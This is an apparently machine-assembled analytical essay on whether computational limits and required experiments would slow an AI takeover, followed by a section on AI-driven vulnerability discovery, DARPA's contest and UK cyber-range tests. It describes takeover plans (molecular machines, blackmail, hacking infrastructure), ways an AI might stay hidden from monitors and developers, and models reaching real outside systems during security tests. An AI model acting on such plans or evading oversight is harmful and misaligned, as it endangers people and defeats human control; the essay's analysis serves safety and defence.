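Some people accept that AI might take over but doubt that it could do so suddenly. They think computational limits defeat any takeover plan that needs a difficult design to work on the first attempt. Even an AI that was a far better designer than any person could fail to get a complicated new machine right the first time. It would have to experiment, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice.

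### Yudkowsky's first-attempt scenario

Much of this argument is about a plan in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). In this plan, an AI with internet access orders custom-made biological molecules from a commercial supplier. It then pays or persuades someone who doesn't know it is an AI to combine the molecules. The result is a microscopic factory that builds better molecular machines, which copy themselves, spread unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

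Yudkowsky called this his "lower-bound model", meaning the least he thought a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do. He expected a real one to do better. He used molecular machines as the example because researchers had already analysed in some detail what physics allows at that scale. Critics used to reply that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold, but he said he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2.

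AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI might develop, objects that an AI would probably doom itself if it suddenly killed everyone in a society like ours, because it would lose the people who keep power stations and chip factories running. Yudkowsky's AI avoids this problem only if its molecular machines can replace the industries it depends on as well as kill people, so the plan needs several new designs to work very well without any testing.

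The same essay gives a reason to doubt that they would. Yudkowsky worries mainly that people will have to make a dangerous AI safe on the "first critical try", although they normally solve hard problems by failing and trying again. He also says that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at something as drastic as destroying the world's AI chips, because others would notice. Both points also apply to an AI trying to take over the world, unless it is so much better at design than people that it doesn't need to fail first.

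### What it costs to calculate a material's properties

A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued in 2023 that no AI could be that good. He says an AI that can read Wikipedia already knows all the laws of physics that matter in daily life, but working out what they imply for a particular object can take an impossible amount of computation. His example is the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED, and transistors depend on it. He asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any new material to within 1 percent.

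In principle, the answer comes from the Schrödinger equation, but as Naam noted, exact solutions are impractical for more than a few electrons. Every electron affects every other, so an exact description needs a separate number for each possible arrangement of all the electrons. If the calculation divides space into K points along each of its three dimensions, describing N electrons takes K^(3N) numbers. The basic unit of table salt has 28 electrons, 11 from sodium and 17 from chlorine. With only 10 points per dimension, just storing its description would take 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

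For titanium dioxide, titotal assumes 1,000 electrons and gets about 10^3000. Rutile, the compound's most common form, has only 76 electrons in its smallest repeating unit, which would lower the figure to 10^228, still hopelessly large. But the calculation only rules out writing the answer down in full on a grid, and physicists have approximate methods that avoid this.

The most popular approach works with the density of electrons instead of tracking them all jointly. Its simplest version, called LDA, treats each electron as if it were moving through a uniform spread of the others, and the computation grows as N^3, where N is the number of electrons. A more accurate method called GW grows as N^4. Suppose, as titotal does, that a 128-core computer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, and ignore any other differences between the methods.

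| Electrons | LDA (grows as N^3) | GW (grows as N^4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

Neither of these times grows exponentially, so more hardware helps a great deal. A machine a million times more powerful would finish the 19,000-year calculation in about a week, and 128 cores is very little computing power compared with an AI data centre.

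Accuracy is a harder problem, because a faster computer running the same method would produce the same wrong answer. In a 2006 comparison that titotal reproduces, LDA often got the band gap wrong by a factor of two or more. The best version of GW did much better but was still off by 7 percent for calcium oxide, 8 percent for diamond and 11 percent for zinc oxide. Titotal knew of no method that could guarantee 1 percent accuracy for every material.

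An AI might invent a better approximation. titotal replies that there is a mathematical limit to the accuracy anyone can reach in a given time, however clever they are. This is true, but he also says that nobody knows where the limit is. He could not rule out large gains from machine learning, which in 2023 mostly made existing methods faster, and he thought quantum computers might eventually help with some problems in chemistry. His argument works only if the strong form of the hardness assumption holds for molecular design. The errors in the comparison are evidence about the methods physicists had, and much weaker evidence about the best possible ones.

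Missing information is a separate obstacle, as it is in election forecasting. Even someone who could solve the Schrödinger equation exactly could not calculate the precise band gap of a particular block of silicon without measuring its impurities, temperature and pressure. titotal makes the same point about guessing a stranger's password from a week of conversation.

### titotal's verdict on the five steps

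titotal divides Yudkowsky's plan into five steps and asks whether an AI could carry out each one in its first few tries, with almost no experiments. He calls a step "incomputable" if it could not. This is a looser idea than intractability, because a step can fail his test through missing data as well as through too much computation.

| Step | What the AI must predict | titotal's guess |
|---|---|---|
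| Use a laboratory without arousing suspicion | How the people involved will react | Easy, but some risk of discovery will always remain |
| Design the first microscopic factory | How new proteins will behave and respond to instructions | Unlikely to be possible |
| Use it to build a better factory | How the first factory will behave | Impossible without mistakes, but mistakes would matter little |
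| Build a weapon | Its effect on every human body | Probably impossible |
| Strike everywhere at once | Conditions all over the Earth | Probably impossible |

titotal stresses that all five verdicts are guesses, and he says he is not an expert on biological weapons. His guess about the first factory is the best supported. A factory that takes instructions through electrical signals must have the right electrical properties, and predicting those is hard for the same reasons as predicting the band gap. The AI would also rely on an uncertain prediction of the proteins' structure, so errors could add up.

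His guesses about the weapon and the worldwide strike depend heavily on Yudkowsky's version of the story. Both steps are so demanding because the plan has to kill almost everyone at once. An AI that wanted control of the world's main sources of power might not need to do that, and could settle for a much less reliable plan.

titotal puts the chance that at least one step is incomputable above 99 percent. Three of the steps look doubtful to him, and if he were 80 percent sure that each of those would fail, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2 percent. But the steps are not independent. If an AI turned out to be good enough at molecular design to build the first factory, he would have reason to think again about the weapon too. If the three steps always succeeded or failed together, the chance of failure would be only 80 percent.

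He also says that if a single step is incomputable, the whole plan is incomputable too. Max H quotes this claim in *10 quick takes about AGI* as an example of an argument with a gap. The claim holds for the plan exactly as written, but an AI that could not carry out one step might replace it with another.

When a critic made a similar objection, titotal answered with an absurd example. If he claimed that a newly switched-on AI could kill everyone within a minute using a burst of gamma rays, and someone proved this impossible, it would be a weak defence to say that the AI is smarter than us and would think of something else. He believed that no tractable plan guaranteed success, though one with perhaps a 0.01 percent chance might exist.

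titotal is right that intelligence alone doesn't show that a workable plan exists. But he chose this plan because Yudkowsky had presented it as a minimum, and refuting it doesn't rule out other plans. He accepts this and says his analysis doesn't show that world domination is out of reach. He also doubts that a real AI would choose this plan.

### More time, more mistakes, more chances of discovery

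Even if titotal is right about the design steps, an AI could try to solve them by experiment. He thinks this would change a takeover attempt in three ways.

If every design worked the first time, the plan could take days or weeks, and people would have almost no time to react. It would probably take longer if the AI had to find out why its proteins didn't work, because it may need to buy property, equip a laboratory, hire staff, invent a cover story and then ship samples elsewhere for analysis. A working molecular factory would probably speed up the experiments, but the AI would still be trying to build one.

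An AI that has to rely on approximations cannot avoid every error, even if it reasons perfectly. It can use experiments to catch errors, but some errors cannot be undone. For example, a suspicious janitor might report the laboratory, or an unforeseen chemical reaction in the atmosphere might set off the weapons early.

Each experiment an AI runs to prepare a takeover is another chance for people to discover the plan, especially if they are looking. While the AI stays secret, it can collect resources and use people who don't know what they are helping with. It would be much weaker in an open war, because people can live without computers or electricity and it cannot. titotal thinks that people who knew they were fighting for survival would be willing to shut down power grids and bomb data centres. Even planning could get the AI caught or replaced. If a model secretly spends half its computation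 modelling proteins, its developers may investigate why it is so slow or switch to a faster one.

Gwern's arithmetic about long plans can also work against an AI that needs secrecy. If each experiment independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing the AI, its chance of getting through 300 experiments undiscovered is only about 5 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent per experiment, that chance rises to about 74 percent. The AI's chance of staying hidden therefore depends heavily on how closely people watch. titotal suggests that looking for unauthorised experiments by AI systems, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, could be an important safety measure.

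### Luuk's model of intelligence, knowledge and control

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to make the argument about time precise. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, separates three things that discussions of superintelligence often run together:

- **Intelligence (I)** is how good an agent is at proposing hypotheses that turn out to be right, compared with another agent that has the same knowledge and the same amount of computation.
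- **Knowledge (K)** is the set of relevant facts it can look up without running experiments or breaking into anything.
- **Control (C)** is the set of actions it can actually take with its permissions, tools and physical access.

He gives each a score from 0 to 1 and writes an agent's power to affect the world as IKC + KC + C. IKC is the power that comes from making new discoveries, KC from following known procedures, and C from authority alone, such as that of a dictator of ordinary ability. Every term contains C, so an agent that cannot act has no effect, however intelligent it is.

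If all three scores are 0.1, the total is 0.111. Increasing intelligence to the maximum of 1 raises the total only to 0.12, while doubling control doubles it to 0.222. This result should not count as evidence that control matters more than intelligence, because it follows from the formula Luuk chose. He says the formula is a way to keep track of the different routes to power, not a measured law. An intelligent agent may be able to increase its control by hacking or persuasion. Luuk allows for this but treats how quickly it could happen as a separate question.

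#### The limit on the speedup

The next part of the model concerns how much faster a more intelligent agent makes discoveries. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive. It picks the best one with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is therefore:

β + (1 − β)r

One agent's speedup over another is its chance of picking a productive hypothesis divided by the other's chance. Luuk gives a "regular" agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half of all hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent is only about 1.7 times faster, because the regular agent can often succeed by guessing. If 5 percent are productive, it is 6.2 times faster. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the speedup approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9, but never exceeds it.

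This limit comes from how the model defines intelligence. β cannot be more than 1, so once Luuk gives the regular agent a β of 0.1, no other agent can be more than ten times faster. If he had given it 0.001, the limit would have been 1,000. He did not measure the β of human scientists, and we can't use the formula to determine whether a superintelligence would do research ten or ten thousand times faster than they do.

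#### The simulation

Luuk then simulated agents working through 100 linked hypotheses. The value of each hypothesis depends on some of the others, and an agent can test some only after confirming the ones they build on. In the four harder scenarios, the agent starts with 10 percent of the hypotheses confirmed, and there are nine useless hypotheses for each real one. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital setting and 100 in the physical setting, whichever agent runs it. Two of the four scenarios also have ten gates, which are hypotheses at important junctions where the agent has to wait for authorisation. Luuk ran these four scenarios and two easier ones 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence, for a total of 3,000 runs.

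The figures below are the average times the agents took to make every improvement they could find. The perfect agent always picks the best available hypothesis.

| Setting | Regular (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent (β = 0.9) | Perfect (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Digital with gates | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 |
| Physical with gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 |

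Luuk emphasises that even the perfect agent needs 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. The agent runs roughly nine tests in both settings, so the gap comes from Luuk's choice to make each physical test take a hundred times longer. The simulation therefore illustrates his claim that experiments limit an AI's speed, but does not independently support it.

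Whether the physical setting is slow enough to matter depends on how long each real test takes. If a test takes three months, the superintelligent agent needs about two and a half years and the regular agent about 22 years. If a test takes a day, the superintelligent agent finishes in ten days, which is within the "minutes to a couple of weeks" that Luuk counts as fast.

He also concludes that gates are especially effective against superintelligent agents. In the digital setting, they make the superintelligent agent 4.9 times slower and the regular one only 1.6 times slower. But they delay the superintelligent agent by 41 units of time and the regular one by about 56. The gates narrow the superintelligent agent's lead but still leave it almost three times faster. They would protect people mainly if someone used the delay to examine what the AI was doing and could refuse permission.

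Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's "strongest structural commitment". An AI might invent a quicker test, or one that answers many questions at once. He replies that the AI would first have to spend time testing the new method, but he admits that later experiments could then be much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. His agents also run only one test at a time. Running many in parallel would help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and he points out that doing so on a large scale would require a lot of control over the physical world.

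He exempts purely digital activities, such as breaking into networks or manipulating financial systems, because an AI can test ideas about software at computer speed. He recommends putting "physics in the loop" for these activities, with safeguards such as physical keys and approval by several people. His argument therefore gives little reassurance about an AI that can get what it needs through computers alone.

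### How many experiments an AI would need

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reply to this kind of argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they concede that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would still have to wait for results (an example of Amdahl's law). But they think an AI could greatly reduce the waiting by finding the answer in old data, inventing a quicker test, or running many unreliable tests in parallel. It could also skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

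One of their examples is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but the project finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This is good evidence that people can remove a bottleneck once they start working on it. It also fits the middle position quite well, because the fast finish came after about a decade of slower work done in public.

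Yudkowsky and Soares's other main example is general relativity. Astronomers tested Einstein's theory during the solar eclipse of 1919, three and a half years after he completed it (the supplement gives eight). They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for the test, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Luuk prefers the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and didn't detect until 2012. Neither case is much like designing a molecular factory. titotal grants that an AI would know the relevant laws of physics, but objects that it could not calculate their consequences for a complicated object accurately enough.

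Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to answering him in another part of the supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day, so microscopic machines that copy themselves are clearly possible. Evolution produced them without solving the Schrödinger equation, and it is a poor designer. It can only make changes that are useful at every step, which is why the nerve between a giraffe's brain and its throat runs all the way down the neck and back. But evolution used billions of years of trial and error instead of calculation, so algae are much better evidence that such machines can exist than that anyone could design new ones with only a few trials.

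The two authors guess that a superintelligence could do it, because the work seems to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge" with a fairly short testing phase. They add that engineers need only one working design, even if a thousand others fail, and mention the many unworkable aircraft that people designed before the aeroplane. This is a good answer to anyone who says molecular machines are impossible, but a weaker one to titotal, since a thousand failed designs would take time and might attract attention.

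An AI would benefit if its designs did not have to be accurate. In titotal's own field, for example, researchers looking for a new material use a rough simulation to discard perhaps 90 percent of the candidates, apply more demanding simulations to the rest, and then make the few that remain. The simulations only have to be approximately right, because researchers can correct them with laboratory results. An AI working this way would still need experiments, but perhaps very few. How many it would need is the most important question here, and nobody has a good estimate.

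In the discussion below *10 quick takes about AGI*, one reader argued that it is a mistake to ask whether a superintelligence could succeed in a single attempt, because it can try again unless people have already contained it, and it would need far fewer attempts than a person. Max H agreed that molecular technology might require some trial and error, but thought the experiments could be quick or cheap. Another reader replied that difficulty still matters, because a harder plan is easier to stop while people learn to make AI safe. A sceptic in a separate discussion doubted that even 10,000 parallel attempts would be enough. Nobody has measured how a new kind of molecular machinery behaves, and existing data may be as little help in predicting it as everyday observations are in predicting high-energy physics.

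Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests making progress on such disagreements by choosing a specific technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long those workers would need to develop the technology. titotal did part of this for Yudkowsky's plan. He asked whether each step could work with almost no experiments, but he did not ask how many it would need.

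### Experiments that nobody has to hide

The number of experiments matters less if people are happy for the AI to run them. titotal imagines an AI that has to set up a laboratory and invent a cover story, which fits a system that has escaped from its developers. An AI that designs drugs or materials for a company would already have equipment, money and permission. It could learn a lot about molecular design from experiments its owner had asked for, without looking suspicious. In automated laboratories, where robots handle the samples, fewer people would be able to notice something odd.

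Hiding every step this way would be harder. An ordinary company has no reason to build machines that copy themselves in the open air, and titotal notes that testing a weapon could cause deaths that people would investigate. Monitors would therefore have to check what the experiments are for as well as who is running them. If AI systems both plan the research and interpret the results, their owners may struggle to judge its purpose.

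### A takeover without a breakthrough

The largest weakness in the case for a slow, visible takeover is that an AI may not need any new technology. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rest the argument on molecular machines. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they describe AI systems that begin by paying people or blackmailing them with stolen secrets. Systems that hacked critical infrastructure would gain great leverage and could eventually control machinery and robots directly. As evidence that an AI can obtain money, the book mentions a language model with an account on X that asked for funds to rent a server. Donations from its audience brought its holdings to more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.

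The book also contains a fictional takeover by an AI called Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work around the clock. According to the supplement, they deliberately gave Sable no general ability to build things atom by atom. Molecular machines appear only in the ninth chapter, after Sable has become superintelligent. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they describe that chapter as their best guess about what is physically possible.

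They also made the story slower than they think a real takeover might be. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario", and that Sable could plausibly have gone straight to superintelligence if its developers had told it to improve itself as much as possible. So they would still expect disaster even if titotal is right about every step of the 2022 plan. A slow takeover would give people more time to react, but they think people would lose anyway.

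The book doesn't depend on this particular story either. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and that any detailed path becomes very unlikely after a few specific choices. *Why did you pick this setup?* describes Sable's route as one of many that lead to the same endpoint, so they think the outcome is easier to predict than the path. This is reasonable if the routes are really different. If most of them require an AI to stay hidden for months while it gains control of factories and power supplies, good monitoring could block many of them at once, and the number of routes would matter less than it seems.

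*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's critical review of the book, argues that an AI that has to learn from the real world will meet resistance from it. Markets, societies and ecosystems react to whatever the AI does, and some of them may be computationally irreducible, meaning there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to let them run. This is a good reason to doubt any plan that depends on predicting the whole world's reaction, but a weaker reason to expect a takeover to fail, since human conquerors and criminals could not predict those reactions either, and some of them succeeded by adjusting as they went.

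An AI that needs only money, stolen passwords and human helpers could adjust its plans quickly. It could send thousands of messages or try thousands of ways into a computer system, and learn from each failure within seconds. The warning from titotal about discovery still applies, because banks and security teams watch for such attempts. But they already see many from ordinary criminals, and might not realise that some came from an AI with larger aims.

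## Finding flaws in software

An AI that tried to gain power through computers alone would need ways into them. Some would come from people reusing passwords or setting systems up badly. Others would come from vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that let someone make it do what its owner did not intend. A theorem from 1951 implies that no program can always tell flawed software from sound software. In practice, this limit is a much bigger problem for defenders than for attackers.

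### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his doctoral dissertation, says that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem covers what a program does, such as whether it will ever delete its user's files, but not how its code is written, such as whether it contains the word "print", which anyone can check.

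The proof shows that a perfect flaw detector would solve the halting problem. Suppose a detector could always determine whether a program would ever delete the user's files. For any program A, we could write a program B that runs A in a sealed-off area where A cannot touch any files, then deletes the user's files. B would delete the files if and only if A finishes, so running the detector on B would reveal whether A finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every A, so the detector cannot exist.

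The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a program running on it must either finish or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. But even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 possible states, so waiting for a repeat is not a practical test.

The theorem allows a detector that sometimes gives no answer. It also allows one that never approves an unsafe program but rejects some safe ones.

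### Finding one flaw and excluding all of them

An attacker needs only one input that makes the program misbehave, not a perfect detector, and anyone can confirm the flaw by running the program on that input. With unlimited time, an attacker would be sure to find any flaw that exists by running the program on the first possible input for one second, then on the first two for two seconds each, then on the first three for three seconds each, and so on. If there is no flaw, the search never ends, and the attacker can never conclude from it that the program is safe.

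"Eventually" could mean trillions of years, so a more practical question is whether any input of at most n bits makes the program misbehave within T steps. If n and T count towards the problem's size, this question is in NP, because running the program on such an input is enough to confirm a "yes". It is also NP-hard, which makes it NP-complete. A short program can read its input as a setting of the variables in a 3-SAT problem and misbehave only if the setting satisfies every condition, so finding the flaw would mean solving the 3-SAT problem. A defender wants to know whether every input within the limits is safe, and nobody knows a kind of short evidence that would show this for every safe program.

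The basic hardness assumption therefore implies that no efficient method finds every flaw, even within these limits. A saboteur could hide a flaw that only the answer to a very hard puzzle would trigger, and a superintelligence might never find it. But most flaws are programmers' mistakes, which nobody designed to be hard to find.

### Solvers and random testing

Programmers have two main automatic methods of looking for flaws, and neither is guaranteed to find them. The first uses the same kind of solver that handles large planning problems. It treats the input as an unknown, follows the code towards a suspicious line, and records the condition that the input must meet at each fork. Suppose a program crashes only when its input x, a 32-bit number, satisfies 3x + 7 = 1,000,000,000. A solver finds the answer, 333,333,331, almost at once, while blind guessing would take about 4.3 billion tries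 on average. The method works poorly when there are too many routes through the code, and thirty forks in a row give more than a billion routes.

The second method is random testing, or fuzzing, which runs the program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to find ones that make it crash. Modern tools keep any input that reaches a new part of the code, and then alter it further. Suppose a flaw lies behind four checks, each of which requires one character to have the right value out of 256. Guessing all four at once takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. A tool that can detect when each check passes can find the characters one at a time, which takes about 1,000 tries if it changes only the relevant character. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of checks only if the tool can't detect partial progress.

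Language models add a rough understanding of what the code is for. A model can read a program, guess where the programmer went wrong and propose an input that might trigger the mistake. It doesn't need to be right very often, because running the program quickly exposes a wrong guess. The attacker can do all this on a private copy of the software, so an AI would attract no attention until it attacked a real system. An AI designing new molecules, by contrast, might be detected through its experiments.

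### Why one search helps the attacker more

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a search finds each of them with a probability of 5 percent, independently of the others. An attacker who runs the search once will find at least one flaw with a probability of 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 percent. A defender who runs the same search will find about five and leave about 95. The defender can keep searching, but needs a lot of patience:

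| Searches by the defender | Flaws left on average | Attacker's chance of finding at least one in a single search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 95 | 99.2% |
| 10 | 60 | 95% |
| 50 | 8 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.6 | 3% |

If AI makes each search for flaws cheap, a large software company can afford a hundred of them, so cheaper searches help defenders as well as attackers. However, the figures are for a defender that fixes every flaw found and adds no new ones.

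They also assume that every search is independent, which matters even more. Suppose five of the flaws are easy and every search finds them, while the other 95 are too hard for any existing tool. A single search still finds five flaws, but a defender who searches first can fix all five, leaving the attacker none to find, at least until someone builds a better tool. Real software probably lies between these extremes.

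An attacker may also need more than one flaw. If a network has three layers of protection with five flaws in each, the same search finds a way through any given layer 23 percent of the time, but through all three only about 1 percent of the time.

### From 20 flawed programs to a thousand browser bugs

In 2016, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for machines that attack and repair software without human help. The contestants used methods such as random testing and solver-based analysis on simplified programs (*ATLANTIS*, 2025). They exploited only 20 of the 87 flawed programs (*Rise of the HaCRS*, 2017).

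DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software and gave the teams access to language models. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how it worked. Seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help, on software including one program of 4.9 million lines. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written for the contest so that the models could not have seen them in training. To get credit for discovering a flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered it, which earned up to two points. A patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program earned up to six.

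DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, up from 37 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. The systems patched 43 of the 63 and also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. The maintainers of the affected project found one of these at about the same time, which is a small sign that different searchers sometimes find the same flaws.

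DARPA gave an average cost of about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" here meant a successful submission, which could be a triggering input, a patch or a correct judgement about a bug report. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, including on patches, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. This is still cheap compared with the damage a serious flaw can do.

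The final scores are a poor guide to how well the systems could find flaws. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Several systems stalled, perhaps because one of the programs needed about a terabyte of disk space. The teams' methods had a lot in common. Five of the seven teams used their language models' attempts, including the failed ones, as starting points for their random testers.

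AI systems have since found many more flaws in software that people use every day:

- Google's Big Sleep found twenty unknown flaws in widely used open-source programs, according to Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*.
- A system from the company AISLE found all twelve of the flaws that the OpenSSL project announced in January 2026. OpenSSL is a library that many programs use to encrypt internet traffic. Schneier, in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the company's account.
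- Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems when told to, as Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* mentions.
- With AI's help, Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases of its Chrome browser, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. The figures come from Paganini (2026), in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*.

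The Chrome figures are the most revealing because Google's earlier methods must have missed many flaws despite years of intensive testing. The count does not show how many flaws are left.

The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded on 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". The hardest flaws may be intractable to find, or the models may not yet have been good enough. The rapid improvement on the "Hard" challenges makes the second explanation more likely.

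### The UK's hardest simulated network

Finding a flaw is only part of breaking into an organisation, because an attacker usually has to get past several protections in turn. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do this in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Human professionals typically need about 20 hours for the attack, according to Blockport. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder simulation of a company that does sensitive research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. Unlike earlier simulations, it had no deliberate weak path for the model to find.

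AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the protected part of the network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

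| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI gave the models only a goal. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways in which the conditions were easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of the standard Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Because of a mistake in the network's setup, the models also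 began with more access than AISI intended and could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

In some ways, the test was harder than a typical attack. The simulated network was small and tidy, with no employees to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old systems that many companies have. AISI also noted that bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. The test is therefore strong evidence that AI can find its own way through a well-designed network that nobody is guarding, but it doesn't show whether the models would have escaped notice.

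AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking ability. OpenAI gives this rating to models that can either create working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. AISI's tests were closer to the second criterion.

### Attacks on real organisations

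In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents didn't require exceptional ability at finding flaws, and computational hardness would not have prevented them.

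Criminals' use of AI took longer to have a visible effect. At the start of November, officials saw record numbers of flaws being fixed but no matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It found that the attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This made them faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working without such tools, and they learned from failures immediately.

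But the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attacks exploited were new. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier. Searching for weaknesses now took less effort, so a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years could be found in minutes.

These findings are compatible with the AISI result, because criminals have no reason to pay for original research when old weaknesses still work. If organisations fix those weaknesses, attackers may turn to the more inventive methods that the strongest models already used in the test.

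### What defenders can do

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that can judge every program, but programmers can still write a program that is provably correct. They can write the program and its proof together, and abandon any design that is too hard to prove correct. This is called formal verification. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof took about 20 person-years. At the same rate, verifying the largest program in DARPA's contest would take more than 11,000 person-years.

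AI could greatly reduce this cost. The systems that now prove open conjectures in mathematics can also write proofs about software, and a small program can check those proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them. But a proof covers only the behaviour in the specification, it holds only if the hardware works as described, and it doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password.

Memory-safe programming languages offer a weaker guarantee but take much less work. Languages such as Rust and Java prevent most programs from reading or overwriting memory they shouldn't. Microsoft said in 2019 that mistakes of this kind caused about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year. Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code unless it can establish that the code is safe, so it also rejects some harmless code. Rice's theorem makes some of these false alarms unavoidable. Other kinds of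 mistakes remain possible, and 12 of the 18 real flaws the teams found in DARPA's contest were in Java programs.

AI can also repair the flaws it finds. In DARPA's contest, the systems submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. Open-source projects accepted 72 security fixes from Google DeepMind's CodeMender in its first six months (The Hacker News, 2025). But a bad patch can break a program or leave the flaw in place. Two of DARPA's finalists had patch accuracy rates of only 32 and 23 percent, though most of the others were above 75 percent. Google DeepMind (2025) had people review every CodeMender patch before submitting it, which limits the speed of the process.

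A patch protects people only once they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. At that rate, an organisation that always installs updates 30 days late has about a thousand publicly known flaws in its copy at any time, though many may not matter to it. If it installs them within a day, it has about 33. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that after the AISI test, the NCSC urged organisations to install patches within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet.

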